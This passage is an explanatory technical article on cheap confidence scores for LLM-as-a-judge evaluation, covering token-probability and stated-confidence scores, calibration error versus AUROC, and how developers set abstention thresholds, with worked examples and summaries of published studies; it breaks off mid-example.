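# Cheap confidence scores for LLM judges: token probabilities, stated confidence and the setting of abstention thresholds

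## What a judge's confidence score is for

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates something, usually text written by another language model. Developers use judges where human raters would be too slow or too expensive. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that developers use them to rank models before deployment and to supply the reward signal that trains new ones. A judge's decision on one case is called its verdict.

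Verdicts come in three common forms, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives sample prompts for each. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers to the same question and the judge picks the better one. In a yes/no check, the prompt contains a claim, often with a source text, and the judge says whether the source supports the claim. In a rating, the judge scores a quality such as accuracy or coherence on a numerical scale, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

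### Why use verdicts selectively

Even the strongest judges get some verdicts wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen LLM judges on public benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, picked the known better answer in 92.5% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench. It scored 93.1% on JudgeBench, where the answers in each pair differ in objective correctness, and 88.4% on HaluEval, where the judge checks whether the evidence in the prompt supports an answer. Faulty labels explain some of the apparent errors on HaluEval. In a manual check of 26 answers where both GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper judge disagreed with the benchmark's label, the evidence failed to support the label in 24.

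Accuracy also depends heavily on the material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on preference pairs from RewardBench and 71% on safety-related pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Exact ratings are harder still. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best of the matched judges on one panel of graded items, a Gemini model, gave the exact level 29.8% of the time, against 51.4% for the rater reference.

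Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *SCOPE* that even a small systematic rate of wrong verdicts can distort a leaderboard or a training signal. For instance, a judge that favours length can push a model towards longer answers. Polling several judges is of limited help. Hossain and colleagues found that their three frontier judges all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three scored 93.3% on RewardBench, barely above the judges' average there, and 68.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF, below their average on that benchmark.

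Selective use of a judge is attractive because its errors cluster. Li and colleagues grouped GPT-6 Astra's cases by how many of thirteen other judges had failed on them. GPT-6 Astra was right 99.7% of the time where all thirteen were right, but only 9.6% of the time where at least ten were wrong, though many of the labels in that second group are questionable. A confidence score is meant to show a developer, with little extra computation, which kind of case the judge is facing, so that she can use the verdicts that are probably right and send the other cases elsewhere.

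### Ten verdicts

A confidence score is a number attached to a verdict that should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right. The developer sets a threshold and uses only the verdicts whose scores reach it. Not using a verdict is called abstention, and the case then stays undecided or goes to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) call this arrangement selective evaluation in *Trust or Escalate*. In their notation, the verdict on case $x$ stands if $c(x) \ge \lambda$, where $c$ is the confidence score and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

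The table lists ten invented verdicts, each a choice between two answers. A verdict counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators, the standard Jung and colleagues also use.

| Verdict | Confidence score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.96 | right |
| 3 | 0.94 | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.88 | right |
| 6 | 0.86 | right |
| 7 | 0.84 | right |
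| 8 | 0.82 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.65 | right |
| 10 | 0.65 | wrong |

With no threshold, the developer uses all ten verdicts, and three are wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, she accepts four, and one is wrong. Coverage is the share of verdicts she accepts, here 40%. Accepted-set error is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, here 25%.

A threshold of 0.83 also accepts verdicts 5, 6 and 7, which are all correct. This raises coverage to 70% and lowers the error rate among accepted verdicts to one in seven, about 14%. A stricter threshold therefore does not always lower the error rate, because a confident error such as verdict 4 makes up a larger share of a smaller accepted set. At 0.94 the error rate drops to zero, but coverage falls to 30%, and three verdicts are far too few for that error rate to be reliable.

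Papers use different names for accepted-set error. Jung and colleagues call it selective risk, while Badshah and colleagues call it the false discovery rate, a term from statistics. Badshah and colleagues and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also score uncertainty instead of confidence. This reverses the scale but leaves the rule the same, so a verdict stands when its score is at or below the threshold.

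### Two cheap scores

Predictive probability is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen verdict label, such as the token "A", as it produces the verdict. Verbalized confidence is the number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes when the prompt asks for its confidence. Predictive probability adds no extra text, but the provider must return token probabilities. Verbalized confidence adds a few tokens, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that it needs only one generation and no access to the model's internals.

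Other scores call the judge several times on the same case and measure how far the results agree. Jung and colleagues' "simulated annotators" method typically prompts the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example judgments, and averages the probabilities. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, or $12,000 per million. Five calls per case would raise the cost of a million cases to roughly $60,000, not counting the longer prompts.

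### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and *Trust or Escalate* uses both. Score calibration means that scores match actual accuracy, so 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 should be right. Threshold calibration means choosing a threshold on labelled examples, called the calibration set, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target.

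The judge in the table has poor score calibration. Someone who took a score of 0.90 to mean at most 10% errors would get 25%. They could still calibrate a threshold, because the labels show where the errors are. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar result from its pilot study, in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the fitting legal holding from a list or abstain. When the list held no correct option, the model still picked one in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 on those wrong picks. These confidence scores were poor as probabilities, but abstaining below 0.90 cut the wrong picks to about the same level as using a separate decision model as a veto. However, nobody could have known to use 0.90 without labelled data.

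The usual measure of score calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of all verdicts. With bins of width 0.1, the table has three occupied bins. Verdicts 1 to 4 have an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.20. Verdicts 5 to 8 average 0.85 with the same accuracy, a gap of 0.10. Verdicts 9 and 10 average 0.65 and are right half the time, a gap of 0.15. So

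$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.15.$$

GPT-6 Luna's ECE in the legal pilot was 0.29.

### How well a score ranks

A threshold cuts a ranking in two, and for that purpose the size of the numbers matters less than their order. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones; *CALIBER* (2026) calls the same property failure prediction. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong case at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. A tie counts as half a win, as in the formula that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives:

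$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|I_+||I_-|}\sum_{i \in I_+}\sum_{j \in I_-}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\Bigr]$$

$I_+$ is the set of right verdicts, $I_-$ is the set of wrong ones, and $s$ is the score. A value of 1 means the score separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

Seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs. Three right verdicts score above verdict 4, six score above verdict 8, and six score above verdict 10, with one more tied with it. Counting the tie as half a win gives 15.5 wins, so the AUROC is 15.5/21, or about 0.74.

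ECE and AUROC can move separately. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.15 from every score in the table. The average score now equals the judge's accuracy of 0.70, and ECE falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. No pair has changed order, so the AUROC is still 0.74. Nor has she gained anything for abstention: every set of verdicts that she could accept before, she can accept now with a threshold 0.15 lower, and with exactly the same errors. (ECE also depends on the bins. Had she used one bin for everything, the shifted scores would have an ECE of zero.)

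### A score that never varies

If the judge instead gives all ten verdicts a score of 0.70, they fall into one bin whose average score and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same numbers as an example of perfect calibration. But all 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect verdict are ties, so the AUROC is 10.5/21, or 0.5. A threshold of 0.70 or less accepts every verdict, at 30% error, and any higher threshold accepts none. These are the only two outcomes, however many labelled examples the developer collects.

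A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, sort support tickets into eight categories and state its confidence. With examples in the prompt, it wrote 1.000 for each of 1,000 tickets and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then recalibrated the score with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing map from the raw score to the accuracy on separate labelled tickets. The map turned every 1.000 into 0.480, which lowered ECE from 0.54 to about 0.02 but left AUROC at 0.500. Under Gupta's cost assumptions, automatic routing was worthwhile only at a probability of 0.80 or more, so the rule sent every ticket to a person.

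Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model kept moving between a few high confidence values whether its answers were right or wrong. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But one of them, a measure of behavioural consensus, had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of cases with different scores. ECE alone would not have revealed this gap, though its size is uncertain because the signals covered partly different questions.

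Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, because it does not show whether the scores themselves are meaningful. They are right when someone acts on the score itself, as Gupta did in deriving the 0.80 cut-off from costs. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC instead, because verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully. AUROC seems the better choice for abstention with a labelled calibration set, because labels can correct the scale but cannot separate verdicts that the judge scored the same.

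Anyone who wants to run a judge with abstention has to find out how well predictive probability or verbalized confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones on their own kind of case. The ranking is good enough if some threshold leaves few errors among the accepted verdicts and still accepts a useful share of all verdicts.

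## Taking the score from token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the next token is the verdict, its probability can serve as a confidence score.

### From two logits to a score

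The developer first writes a prompt that asks the judge for a single token. It might end with "Reply A if the first answer is better and B if the second is better. Write nothing else." The labels must differ in their first token. "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" start with the same token, so the judge's choice would appear only at a later one.

She then runs the judge and reads the logits of the allowed labels at the position of the verdict. Suppose A has a logit of 5 and B a logit of 3. Softmax over these two labels alone gives

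$$p(A) = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{3}} = \frac{148.4}{148.4+20.1} \approx 0.88.$$

The verdict is A, and its score is 0.88, the larger of the two probabilities. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 15 and 13 would give the same score. For any set $V$ of allowed labels with logits $z$, the rule is

$$c(x) = \max_{v \in V} \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}.$$

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) uses the same softmax over the valid options to get confidence scores for multiple-choice answers.

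Some providers return logprobs instead of logits. If the API gives −0.22 for A and −2.22 for B, taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.11. The remaining 9% belongs to tokens outside the allowed set, such as "The" or a lower-case "a". Dividing 0.80 by the sum of 0.91 gives 0.88 again. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) skips this division and uses the verdict token's raw probability, here 0.80. Either score can work, but each needs its own threshold.

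Several tokens can stand for the same label. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning, such as "two" and "2". Their judges also write other text around the rating, so the researchers look for the rating token at the position where it most often occurs. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. A developer who reads the wrong one may get a tiny probability for a verdict that the judge was very likely to give.

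### Expected ratings and their spread

A judge that rates on a scale of 1 to 5 has five allowed labels. The largest probability still works as a score, but it ignores the fact that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. G-Eval, a 2023 method for judging generated text, uses the whole distribution. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes out the steps of the evaluation. The final rating is then the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their normalised probabilities $p_s$:

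$$\mu = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \, p_s$$

The standard deviation of the same distribution measures how far the ratings spread around that average:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{5} p_s \,(s-\mu)^2}$$

The table shows two invented summaries. The judge's most likely rating is 4 for both, with a probability of 0.5.

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Expected rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
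| Summary X | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Summary Y | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The largest probability is the same in both cases, but the spread differs. The right score depends on what counts as an error. If only the exact rating counts as correct, 0.5 is the appropriate score for both. If a rating within one point is good enough, the developer can add up the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5, which gives 1.0 for X and 0.7 for Y. A larger spread means more uncertainty, so a threshold on the spread is an upper limit.

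The expected rating is also often a better verdict than the single most likely rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two on preference pairs, with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B as judges. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the gain came from pairs where the most likely ratings tied. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time on a scale of 1 to 9, this happened in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected ratings were 72% accurate on those pairs.

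The same averaging works on finer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate answers from 0 to 100, and gives the example of a judge that puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", for a rating of 34. The paper's formula sums over the numeric tokens without normalising their probabilities. If a tenth of the probability went to other tokens, with the same 60:40 split between "30" and "40", the rating would drop from 34 to about 31, so it is safer to normalise first.

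### Verdict before or after the reasoning

Many judge prompts ask for written reasoning before the verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. This changes what the probability measures. If $r$ stands for the reasoning, the judge's overall probability of reaching verdict $v$ on case $x$ is

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r).$$

A single pass shows $p(v \mid x, r)$ only for the reasoning it produces. Suppose a judge would argue for A in 70% of passes and for B in the other 30%, and each time would give that verdict a probability of 0.99. Every pass then yields a score of 0.99, although the judge would choose A only about 70% of the time. The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the judge writes, because once the text says, for example, that the second answer contains an error, it almost determines the verdict.

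Xie and colleagues measured the size of the effect by having judges compare two Llama 2 models' answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a set of demanding chatbot tasks. One prompt asked for the verdict and then a short explanation, and the other asked for the explanation first. The table gives the average probability of the verdict token for the six general-purpose judges.

| Judge | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
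|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.990 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.848 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.999 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.988 |

Xie and colleagues welcome the increase because they think step-by-step reasoning makes the evaluation less ambiguous. They may be partly right, since reasoning did help GPT-4o to decide. It called a tie on about 54 of the 80 questions when it gave the verdict first, and on only 13 when it reasoned first. But a higher average doesn't show whether the decisions were right, and it is hard to rank decisions by their scores when nearly all the scores are close to 1.

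Wang, Zhang and Choi regard the same effect, which they call sharpening, as a loss. Once the model commits to one line of reasoning, its judgment distribution no longer reflects the uncertainty it had at the start. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, the standard deviation of that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

However, leaving out the reasoning can reduce accuracy. In the same study, omitting it helped in 30 of 40 comparisons where the judge rated the answers and the expected rating decided which was better, but mostly hurt where the judge had to name the better answer directly. When naming the answer directly, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench, and Prometheus-2-7B from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o improved from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lost 1.4 points on MT-Bench.

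On this evidence, putting the verdict first is a sensible default for a strong judge. For a small judge that compares answers directly, reasoning before the verdict may matter more than getting an informative score. A developer who wants an explanation for her records can ask for it after the verdict, as in Xie and colleagues' first prompt, because later text cannot change a probability the model has already computed.

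### Format, wording and answer order

Scores are often near 1 when the judge outputs JSON. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that with JSON output, nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 7. The judge in that paper also writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict, so the JSON format may not be the main cause. If a pipeline needs JSON, the developer can at least put the verdict field before the analysis field.

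The wording of the instruction also affects token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, keeping each model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The probabilities also separated correct from incorrect answers better after that prompt, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the change came from the instruction, and little from whether "Answer:" was at the end of the question or the start of the reply.

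These were short free-text answers, and a judge's one-letter verdict should be less sensitive. When Kim and Kang had the models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, the AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average. But a modest shift in the scores can still move many verdicts across a threshold. Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold with the same prompt in which the score will be used. For a judge, this means rechecking the threshold on labelled examples after renaming the labels or rewording the instruction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the choice of tokens that represent an answer also affects measured confidence.

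In a pairwise comparison, the score also depends on which answer comes first, because judges tend to favour one position. If a judge scores an answer 0.88 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the 0.88 partly reflects its position. Xie and colleagues, like Wang, Zhang and Choi, query the judge in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

### How informative the probabilities are

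*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that token probabilities can be informative. One of its methods, P(True), resembles a judge's task because the model rates a proposed answer. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) cites the paper among the evidence that model probabilities are informative but not automatically well calibrated.

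Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied pure language models, before any training on human preferences. Judges are usually chat models, which have had such training, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a quick experiment, they found that RLHF models looked very miscalibrated. They explain that this training pushes a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Using the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tasks.

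*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) defines temperature scaling as dividing all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. Developers learn $T$ from held-out data. With $T = 2.5$, the logit gap of 2 in the first example shrinks to 0.8, and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.69. A score of 0.999 drops to 0.94.

With two labels, this changes every score but never their order, because a larger gap still gives a larger score. Like subtracting 0.15 from every score in the table of ten verdicts, it therefore makes no difference to abstention once the threshold is adjusted. (With three or more labels, the order can change.)

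Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from later work that instruction tuning and RLHF still hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a developer cannot simply look up how well calibrated a current judge's probabilities are.

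Xie and colleagues compared LLM judges' confidence with their accuracy on 220 cases that they built from material about the 2024 Olympics, with labels from three human annotators. All six general-purpose judges were most accurate when their confidence score was 0.8 or higher. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell with its score, from 68% at 0.8 or higher to 63% between 0.6 and 0.8 and a third between 0.4 and 0.6.

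Few scores were low, though. The judges in this test reasoned before giving a verdict, and their average score was between 0.97 and 0.99. At least four-fifths of the verdicts must therefore have scored 0.8 or higher, and accuracy in that group ranged from 58% for Llama-2-70B to 72% for GPT-4o-mini. A threshold of 0.8 would have accepted most verdicts, and roughly a third of those accepted would have been wrong. A threshold of 0.99 might have done better, but Xie and colleagues do not divide the group further.

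Their results also show why each judge needs its own threshold. When the judges rated the same Llama-2-7B answers on MT-Bench with the rating first, GPT-4o's average confidence score was 0.417 and Llama-2-70B's was 0.953. Xie and colleagues suspect that Llama-2-70B was so confident because it was judging a model from its own family. Scores also vary with the material being judged. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's average score for pairwise verdicts was 0.11 higher on a second set of questions.

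### Which providers return logprobs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read all of its logits. Qi and colleagues did this with three Qwen3.5 models by passing the finished text through the model once more and reading the probability of the verdict token.

Commercial providers are more restrictive. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic returned no logprobs for any Claude model. OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models while reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with reasoning effort set to "none". Several other providers documented no logprob support. These rules may have changed for newer models, so developers should check the current API documentation for the exact model and reasoning setting they plan to use.

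Under OpenAI's rule, developers must choose between a judge that reasons and a judge with a predictive probability. Choosing the reasoning judge may lose little, since a probability read after long reasoning would probably be close to 1 anyway. Developers using a Claude judge did not have this choice in March 2026 and had to ask the model for its confidence or call it several times.

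## Asking the judge to state its confidence

Any model can give a stated, or verbalized, confidence. But the number depends on what the model has learned to write when asked how sure it is, so the prompt needs some care.

### Choosing a prompt

The cheapest prompt asks for the verdict and the confidence in one reply:

> Which answer is better? On the first line, write A or B. On the second line, write the probability, from 0 to 100, that your choice is correct. Write nothing else.

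If the judge writes "A" and then "85", the verdict is A and its confidence score is 0.85. The number should come after the verdict, because a number that comes first has no verdict to rate and can only reflect how hard the case looks.

Alternatively, the developer can show the judge its finished verdict in a second call:

> Here are a question, two answers and a verdict. The verdict is that A is better. How likely is this verdict to be correct? Reply only with a number from 0 to 100.

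Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, call this self-probing. They based it on the observation that people often spot others' mistakes more easily than their own. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, it most consistently improved on a plain request. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got the opposite result when they asked ChatGPT for the probability in a second turn of the same conversation. On science questions, ECE was 0.340 with the second turn, compared with 0.234 when ChatGPT gave the answer and probability together. A second call also makes the judge reread the whole case, so a single call is the better default.

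"How likely is your verdict to be correct?" is a more precise question than "How confident are you?", because correctness can be checked against labels. Xiong and colleagues asked for "confidence" but included a note defining it as the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. A judge's prompt can also specify the standard for correctness, for example by asking for the probability that most human annotators would choose the same answer.

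The scale seems to matter less. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. AUROC was 0.73 with numbers from 0 to 100, 0.71 with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and 0.68 with a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. However, changing the format can make replies unusable. When Kim and Kang switched from a 0-to-1 scale to whole percentages, Llama-3-8B left out the required "Probability:" label so often that only 26% of its replies were usable. For each of the other four models, at least 99% were usable. A developer needs a rule for replies without a readable number, and the safest is to treat them as abstentions.

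### Early results on factual questions

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities.

Most of these models did not return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The table shows GPT-4's results when it was asked for one guess and its probability. "Area" is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, or the average accuracy of the accepted answers over all levels of coverage.

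| | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Area, sampled | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |

Across the five models and three datasets, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases but the larger area in only 8. The area matters more for deciding when to abstain, and the two scores were about even on it outside TruthfulQA.

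Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, lowered ECE further. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056, but the area also fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815. A pairwise judge has only two possible answers, so the equivalent prompt asks for the probabilities that A is better and that B is better.

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most of the stated confidence values were between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five, but accuracy was much lower. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. GPT-3's was 0.513, about the same as guessing.

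With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of a set of school maths problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, but because the scores were identical, they were as useless for abstention as GPT-4o-mini's constant 1.000 on support tickets. Better prompts generally reduced ECE in this study but improved AUROC much less.

The two papers' findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than a sampled probability and still be far too high. The low AUROC is the more serious problem for abstention.

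Newer models still give extreme values. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked 15 model configurations, including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash, to estimate how likely a statement was before and after they received new information. Jhang compared asking for a single probability with asking for five estimates and a weight for each, then averaging them. In every configuration, the averaged estimates fell at the ends of the scale less often than single probabilities did, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, they also changed less in response to the new information. The dataset records only whether the probability should rise or fall, so the experiment cannot show whether averaging helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

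### From trivia to verdicts

Tian and colleagues restrict their conclusions to short questions that test factual recall. A judge's stated confidence could be less informative because its task is different. A model answering a trivia question either recalls the fact or does not, and it may have learned to tell which. A judge often goes wrong by missing a flaw or by weighing length or style differently from the human annotators, and it may have no signal that it has made a mistake.

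The range of sensible values is also narrower when a judge chooses between two answers. A confidence below 50% would mean that the judge should have picked the other answer, so only the upper half of the scale is useful. A model guessing at an open question can reasonably state 10%.

A judge also has to assess text that it did not write. Kim and Kang came closest to this situation in a side experiment with their five open models. They supplied an answer in place of the model's own guess, and the model wrote only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of the pairs and the same confidence in 46%. If ties count as half a win, the correct answer won 55% of the time.

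The models' stated confidence also varied with wording. On TriviaQA, they gave one correct form of an answer 0.114 more confidence than another, apparently because it was closer to how they would have written it. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although nobody had told it which was its own.

These models are small, and a pairwise judge can compare two answers side by side, which should be easier than rating one alone. The experiment more closely matches a yes/no check, where the judge sees a single claim. Kim and Kang conclude that a threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from other sources. A developer should therefore set it on the kind of text the judge will evaluate.

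### Why comparisons of the two scores disagree

Some studies find stated confidence better than token probability, and others find the reverse. Kim and Kang's main experiment offers one explanation. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the answers' token probabilities with the confidence the model had stated for the same answers.

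Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons. It beat token probability by 0.134 when the researchers read that probability after the bare question, but lost by 0.055 when they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer. Switching prompts changed the gap by an average of 0.189, which is more than the initial average gap of 0.145. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 17 of the 20 settings.

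The ECE comparison was just as unstable, with an average change of 0.287 against a starting gap of 0.304. The better score switched in 8 settings under each measure, counting only switches distinguishable from statistical noise. The effect also appeared in four larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. By contrast, changing the ECE estimator moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

Tian and colleagues' comparison also depends on its protocol, which estimated probabilities from ten samples. The comparison that matters for a judge uses its actual prompt, and there token probability ranked these models' own answers slightly better. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, as a pairwise judge does, the same score always had the higher AUROC.

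### How a model arrives at the number

Stated confidence might only restate the token probability, in which case asking for it would add nothing when logprobs are available. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by examining activations, the internal numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

The prompt contained a question, Gemma 3 27B's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. Any sign of confidence in those activations must have formed before the model reached the request.

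The researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguishes high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. The stated confidence rose when they added this direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. Making the same change one token later had no effect. In another experiment, they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell even though the question and answer had not changed.

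Kumaran and colleagues then blocked the flow of information between parts of the prompt. Preventing the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test, while preventing it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%. Gemma thus seems to assess its answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it when prompted for a rating. The researchers regard this as the main route but not the only one. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for the most part, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

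Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%, so stated confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack.

Stated confidence still had a lower AUROC in the same experiment, at 0.71 against 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the assessment is finished before the request for confidence arrives, rewording the request should change the scale of the numbers more easily than the information behind them. That would help explain why Xiong and colleagues' prompts lowered ECE but did little for AUROC.

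### Too few distinct values

A model asked to state its confidence as a number uses very few different values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B, an open model, label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. These sentences are the test set of SST-2, a standard benchmark. The model could state any confidence from 0 to 100 but used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It stated a confidence of 95 for more than half of its labels.

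The same pattern appeared on three other tasks: five-level sentiment, question topics and the relevance of products to search queries. On average across the four tasks, 92% of Qwen3-32B's scores fell on its five most common values, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the share was 96%. A scale from 0 to 9 made the clustering worse, and reasoning before the answer barely changed it.

A threshold cannot divide verdicts that have the same score. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts:

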